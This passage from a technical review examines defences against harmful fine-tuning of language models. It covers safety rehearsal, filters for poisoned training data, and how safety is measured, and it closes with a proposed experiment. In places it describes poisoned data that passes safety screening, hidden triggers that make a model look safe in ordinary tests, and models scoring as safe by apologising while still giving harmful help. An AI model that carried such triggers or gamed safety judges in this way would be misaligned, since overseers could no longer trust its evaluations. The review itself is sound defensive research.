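| BDS | 0–100% | Other harmful sources, identity-shifting prompts | None |
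| Antibody | 0–25% | 100 harmful examples from another source | None |
| GradShield | 9–90% | Identity-shifting examples | One change to the opening words |

GradShield still held attack success to 7% when harmful answers opened with "I" instead of "Sure". This test is narrow because it changes only the feature that the score obviously depends on. Hu, Huang and colleagues also exclude hidden triggers and ciphers, which can leave a model looking safe in ordinary tests. GradShield starts filtering only after a failed safety test, so it would never filter data that had this effect. In Antibody's test with another source, harmful examples still received low scores, but the paper doesn't report how the fine-tuned model behaved.

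Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Data can also do damage without being hostile, as the context confusion experiments showed with appropriate advice.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean, contrasting data can strengthen the effect of some poisoned data. Refusals are clean data that contrast with harmful compliance, so a developer can't assume that rehearsal merely dilutes a hostile set. The experiments used small models and mostly harmless traits, such as a preference for owls. They did not test safety rehearsal, so they don't show how large the risk is for refusals. But Clarke and colleagues note that the effect can occur naturally, so it may matter even when nobody planned it.

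A selector that picks the refusals least like the suspect data might increase this risk, though nobody seems to have tested that. It is safer to remove suspect examples before adding refusals, and to compare the model with one fine-tuned on the same data without rehearsal.

### What selection adds to filtering

None of these papers compares ways of choosing the safety examples, but they show that rehearsal can make another defence much more effective. Nguyen and colleagues combined Lisa with Booster, an earlier method that hardens a model before fine-tuning. The figures are percentages of harmful replies, averaged over film reviews, news classification and mathematics, when a fifth of the task data was harmful.

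| Model | Booster | Booster and Lisa | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.08 | 1.84 | 1.32 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 3.21 | 1.67 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.27 | 2.72 | 4.71 |

The combination comes close to Antibody on two models and beats it on the third, without specially selecting safety examples. Compared with Booster alone, it lowered average task accuracy by 2.6 percentage points for Llama-2 and hardly changed it for the other two.

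The BDS experiments suggest that selection would do little more to reduce harmful replies once the weights are in place. With 30% of the task data harmful, mixing in 1,000 safe examples left 11.2% of replies harmful, and adding the weights reduced this to 1.2%. In a separate test with 10% harmful data, BDS kept harmful replies below 2% with only 100 safe examples. Choosing those 100 more carefully could lower the rate by less than two percentage points, though it might also reduce over-refusal.

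DualSelect, tested on task data with openly harmful pairs, gives the most direct estimate of what selection adds. Filtering and random safety examples raised the safety win rate by almost 31 points, and choosing the safety examples well instead of at random added about seven more.

The formula for competing answers also supports filtering first. With 100 harmful answers and 100 refusals, removing 95 of the harmful answers raises the predicted refusal rate from 50% to 95%. Reaching 95% by rehearsal alone would take 1,900 refusals. Better-chosen refusals may generalise further, but they don't reduce the number of harmful answers.

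A provider could therefore rank its refusals with a fixed likelihood ratio before any customer data arrive, and filter each customer's file separately. If it also wants the forgetting score, it can run the trial on the filtered file and use the result to allocate only part of the rehearsal budget, so that a hostile customer can't redirect all of it.

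## Testing whether safety was preserved

To find out whether rehearsal preserved a model's safety, a developer has to compare three models: the aligned model, a copy fine-tuned on the task data alone, and a copy fine-tuned with rehearsal. Published experiments often leave out the aligned model. The comparison also requires more than one measure.

### What the measures can miss

The figures in this table are invented. As in the TOSS experiments, the win rate compares each model with the model that had no defence, which therefore scores 50%.

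| Model | Attack success rate | Win rate | Over-refusal | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 5% | 92% | 4% | 40% |
| Fine-tuned without rehearsal | 45% | 50% | 1% | 62% |
| Fine-tuned with rehearsal | 25% | 80% | 2% | 61% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 93% | 100% | 0% |

Despite the 80% win rate, attacks still succeed five times as often as they did against the aligned model. A badly damaged model is easy to beat. On HEx-PHI, even removing random tokens from the task data won 65% of the comparisons for Llama-3. Li and colleagues, who took this measure from Shen and colleagues, give no figures for the original aligned models in their main results.

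A better summary is the share of the damage that rehearsal prevented:

(rate without rehearsal − rate with rehearsal) / (rate without rehearsal − aligned rate)

In the table this is (45 − 25) / (45 − 5), or 50%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo with 250 safety examples, the figures from Qi and colleagues give 38%.

The attack success rate depends heavily on how researchers count successes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that some studies count a prompt as a success if any one of many attempts works. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The rate also depends on the choice of prompts. One published set of "harmful" prompts included ten about political activities, but only one of those clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy prohibits. A model that refuses too much would look safer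 on prompts like these.

Judges also make mistakes, and they may make more of them with one model than with another. If α is the true rate of unsafe replies, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of unsafe replies that the judge catches and FPR is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that are both unsafe half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge catches 76% of one model's unsafe replies and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, the measured rate is 46%. If the figures for the other model are 90% and 30%, its measured rate is 60%.

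*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that surface features such as an apology can sway language models that judge safety. Rehearsal teaches a model to apologise, so the model could get a better safety score by apologising, even if it then gives harmful help.

High agreement between judges is only slightly reassuring. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judges agreed on 95.2% of 250 replies, mostly because nearly all the replies were safe. One judge flagged 21 replies as unsafe and the other flagged 19, so they agreed on only 14 unsafe replies and disagreed on 12. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.67. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends chance-corrected measures.

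A harm score from a judge model adds information about severity, but averaging it mixes severity with frequency. On a scale from 0 to 4, an average of 1 could mean that every reply scored 1, or that a quarter scored 4 and the rest scored 0. Fraser and colleagues show why severity matters. When asked for political insults to use at a family dinner, one fine-tuned model wrote a harmless sentence about the economy and another wrote a list of abuse. The benchmark counted both as carrying out the request, but a separate toxicity score was 0.04 for the first and 0.90 for the second.

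Over-refusal and task accuracy are necessary checks, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Over-refusal tests usually contain harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so they may miss refusals of ordinary requests in the developer's field. Task accuracy doesn't measure safety, but without it a method that prevents the model from learning can look like a good defence.

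### Variation between runs

Fraser and colleagues measured how much safety results vary when nothing important has changed. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, with five random seeds per setting and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, for 150 checkpoints in all. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs carried out 73% or 82% of the unsafe instructions, depending on the seed. That nine-point gap is larger than many differences between selectors in earlier sections.

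Some of the variation comes from testing. At a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's word choice partly random, the results of five tests on the same model varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original ones. One fine-tuned model, asked to write something cruel about Asian students, rebuked the user on one attempt and wrote racist abuse on another.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this effect on 876 harmful prompts, using four aligned models without further fine-tuning. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the judge's label changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one reply per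 prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Prompts that a model complied with more often also had less stable labels, so a model with weakened safety probably needs more replies per prompt.

Repeating the training matters even for selectors that always choose the same examples, because the order of the training examples can still affect the result. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham and colleagues give margins of error for the methods that involve random selection but not for the deterministic ones. With 150 safety examples, the margins on the attack success rate were ±3.7 points for random choice and ±3.0 points for refusals spread over harm categories.

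### What 300 prompts can show

Suppose a developer trains one model with each of two selectors and tests both on 300 harmful prompts. Attacks succeed on 30 prompts for one model (10%) and on 45 for the other (15%). If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 300 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 300) ≈ 0.027

The difference of 5 percentage points is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 10.3 percentage points. With 300 prompts, a test would detect a real difference of this size slightly less than half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 680 prompts.

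Using the same prompts for both models makes the comparison more precise, because the shared difficulty of the prompts cancels out. Suppose 20 prompts succeed against both models, 10 only against the safer one and 25 only against the other. The difference is still 15 prompts, but its standard error is now √(10 + 25) ≈ 5.9 prompts, so the gap is 2.5 standard errors. Overlap like this is realistic, since Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that copies of one pretrained model fail on nearly the same prompts when only the order of their safety training data differs. Models from separate pre-training runs on the same data differed noticeably more, which is a good reason to test a selector on several base models.

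Testing on more prompts can show that two particular models differ, but showing that one selection method is better than the other requires several training runs with each. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of three points, the standard error of the difference is 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points with one run per method, so a five-point gap is weak evidence. With five runs per method, the standard error falls to 1.9 points, and the same gap is reasonably strong evidence. A standard deviation of three points is plausible, because the nine-point range in the experiment by Fraser and colleagues implies one of about four.

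### Chance-constrained fine-tuning

An unchanged average can also hide damage to particular prompts. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) gives each safety example a forgetting score, Δ, which is the rise in its loss relative to the aligned model. If the loss falls by 0.2 on 90 of 100 safety examples and rises by 1.8 on the other ten, the average change is zero.

Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit how many safety examples can get worse. Their *chance constraint* requires Δ, the rise in an example's loss, to be at most τ for at least a fraction 1 − α of the safety examples. They set τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, so the loss may rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the examples.

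Training can't use this rule directly, because a count of violations has no useful gradient. The method replaces it with a stricter condition, that the average of max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0) must be at most α. At each step, the method checks whether the ordinary task update would break this condition and, if so, adds the smallest correction that prevents it. Each step takes about twice as long as in ordinary fine-tuning.

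The main experiments set β to 10, and with τ at 0.1 the expression simplifies to max(10Δ, 0). The condition is then that the average rise in loss, counting improvements as zero, must be at most 0.005. Meeting this limit guarantees the chance constraint. Improvements can no longer cancel out damage, but because the limit is on an average, it gives no extra weight to the worst examples.

Entesari and Fazlyab first trained each of three models on 5,000 BeaverTails responses labelled safe and treated the result as the aligned model. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful, with three seeds. AsFT, one of the other defences they tested, restricts the direction in which the weights can change. The table gives the share of harmful replies, followed by mathematics accuracy, when the task was grade-school mathematics.

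| Model | Aligned | Ordinary fine-tuning | AsFT | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0%, 17.0% | 63.7%, 63.3% | 34.8%, 13.8% | 36.0%, 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6%, 25.0% | 68.1%, 30.0% | 52.9%, 23.5% | 54.8%, 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6%, 17.5% | 89.4%, 35.5% | 79.6%, 20.5% | 79.4%, 26.8% |

Both the chance constraint and AsFT kept the rate of harmful replies close to that of the aligned models in a very hostile setting. But the AsFT models were worse at mathematics than the aligned Qwen models and only slightly better than the aligned Llama. Even with the chance constraint, the smaller Qwen model gained less than a quarter as much accuracy as it did with ordinary fine-tuning. The trade-off was much milder on film reviews, where the smaller Qwen model gave 34.0% harmful replies and reached 95.7% accuracy with the chance constraint, compared with 54.6% and 97.3%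 after ordinary fine-tuning.

But between 35% and 79% of these "aligned" models' replies were harmful, so preserving their level of safety is not much of an achievement. Two of the three had become more harmful than the released model during the BeaverTails training. Entesari and Fazlyab also started from a safer version of the smaller Qwen model, trained with the first stage of Antibody. Its rate of harmful replies rose from 20.4% to 37.8% after film-review training with the chance constraint, and to 34.7% after mathematics training. They suggest that the loss on the safety examples doesn't capture all of the extra safety, and that this model may have needed a tighter limit.

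The forgetting score relies on the same loss, so it may miss the same damage. A better test applies the idea to behaviour by counting the prompts that the aligned model handled safely but the new model doesn't. Both models can fail on 30 of 300 prompts even when 15 of the new model's failures didn't occur before fine-tuning. If most of those 15 concern self-harm, the developer needs to know, and the total wouldn't show it.

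### The missing experiment

A direct test of likelihood-ratio selection would give every selector the same clean pool and budgets. *SPARD* (2026), which selects safety examples by relevance and diversity, is a partial precedent. It draws these examples from one common pool, adds harmful data equal to 10% of the task data, and includes a baseline with 3% randomly chosen safety examples. Comparing six selectors would distinguish between the possible reasons for an improvement.

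| Selector | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Random | How much any rehearsal helps |
| Random within each harm category | How much coverage helps |
| Likelihood under the target model alone | Whether the background model is necessary |
| Likelihood ratio | Whether the proposed method works |
| Forgetting score | Whether selection has to take account of the task |
| Hidden-state method, such as DataRx | Whether internal activations give a better ranking |

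The four methods that rank examples should fill the same category quotas as the second random method, so that any difference comes from the ranking. The experiment should also include the original aligned model and a model fine-tuned without rehearsal.

Budgets of 50, 150, 500 and 1,000 examples would cover the range in which Pham and colleagues saw the benefit of selection appear and then shrink. Their pool of 2,483 examples is too small for the largest budget, because two random selections of 1,000 would share about 400 examples. A pool of 10,000 would reduce the overlap to about 100. A guard model and human checks should remove unsafe responses from the pool before selection. A smaller set of runs on the uncleaned pool would show how much each selector gains by avoiding examples with unsafe responses.

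The reference models could come from the aligned model's family and have 150 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Harmful examples could make up 0%, 10% or 30% of the task data. The learning rate must be high enough that fine-tuning without rehearsal damages safety, or the selectors will have no damage to prevent.

With five seeds, the six selectors, four budgets and three harmful shares require 360 fine-tuning runs for one model and one task. Testing two more scorer sizes for the target-model likelihood and the likelihood ratio brings the total to 600. A sensible first step is to use only a budget of 150 rehearsal examples and harmless task data, which takes 30 runs plus five without rehearsal. The researchers should choose the main comparison in advance, because with so many combinations some selector will probably score best somewhere by chance. The best choice is to compare the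 likelihood ratio with random selection within categories.

The evaluation should give each model at least 700 harmful prompts from sources outside the pool, with several phrasings of each request, because a single phrasing understates how much safety varies. It should also measure over-refusal, task accuracy, and safety in subjects close to the task. People who don't know which selector was used should label a sample of replies from every method, to check whether the judge makes different errors for different selectors.

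A fair comparison must also count the compute spent on selection. Under the earlier assumptions, tuning two 150-million-parameter scorers and scoring 10,000 candidates takes about as much compute as rehearsing 67 more examples. The likelihood ratio with 150 examples should therefore be compared with random selection of both 150 and about 217 examples. The forgetting score can't beat random selection at equal compute, because its trial run alone takes as much as rehearsing 20,000 examples. It makes sense only if the developer can't add more random examples or needs a trial run anyway.

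### Results that would favour or defeat the method

The case for the likelihood ratio would be strong if it preserved safety better than random selection within categories, without more over-refusal or lower task accuracy. This should hold at 150 and 500 examples, on harmless task data, and in at least two model families. The likelihood ratio should also beat a larger random selection that uses the same compute. The method would also be practical if 150-million-parameter scorers worked as well as 8-billion-parameter ones.

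Several results would count against selecting data by likelihood ratio. If the target model alone did equally well, the background model would be unnecessary. If the likelihood ratio did better only on the uncleaned pool, a guard model would be the simpler solution. If the forgetting score clearly did best while the fixed ratio only matched random selection, useful selection would depend on what each task damages, which a single ranking for all tasks cannot reflect. If attack success fell but over-refusal rose by a similar amount, that would suggest the method had only selected blunter refusals.

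A tie with random selection within categories would count against the method only if the measurement were precise enough. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of three points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the methods extends about 4.4 points either way, so they could appear tied despite a useful gain of three points. Reducing the standard error of the difference to one point would take 18 runs per method. If the methods still tied, random selection would be the better choice because it needs no reference models.
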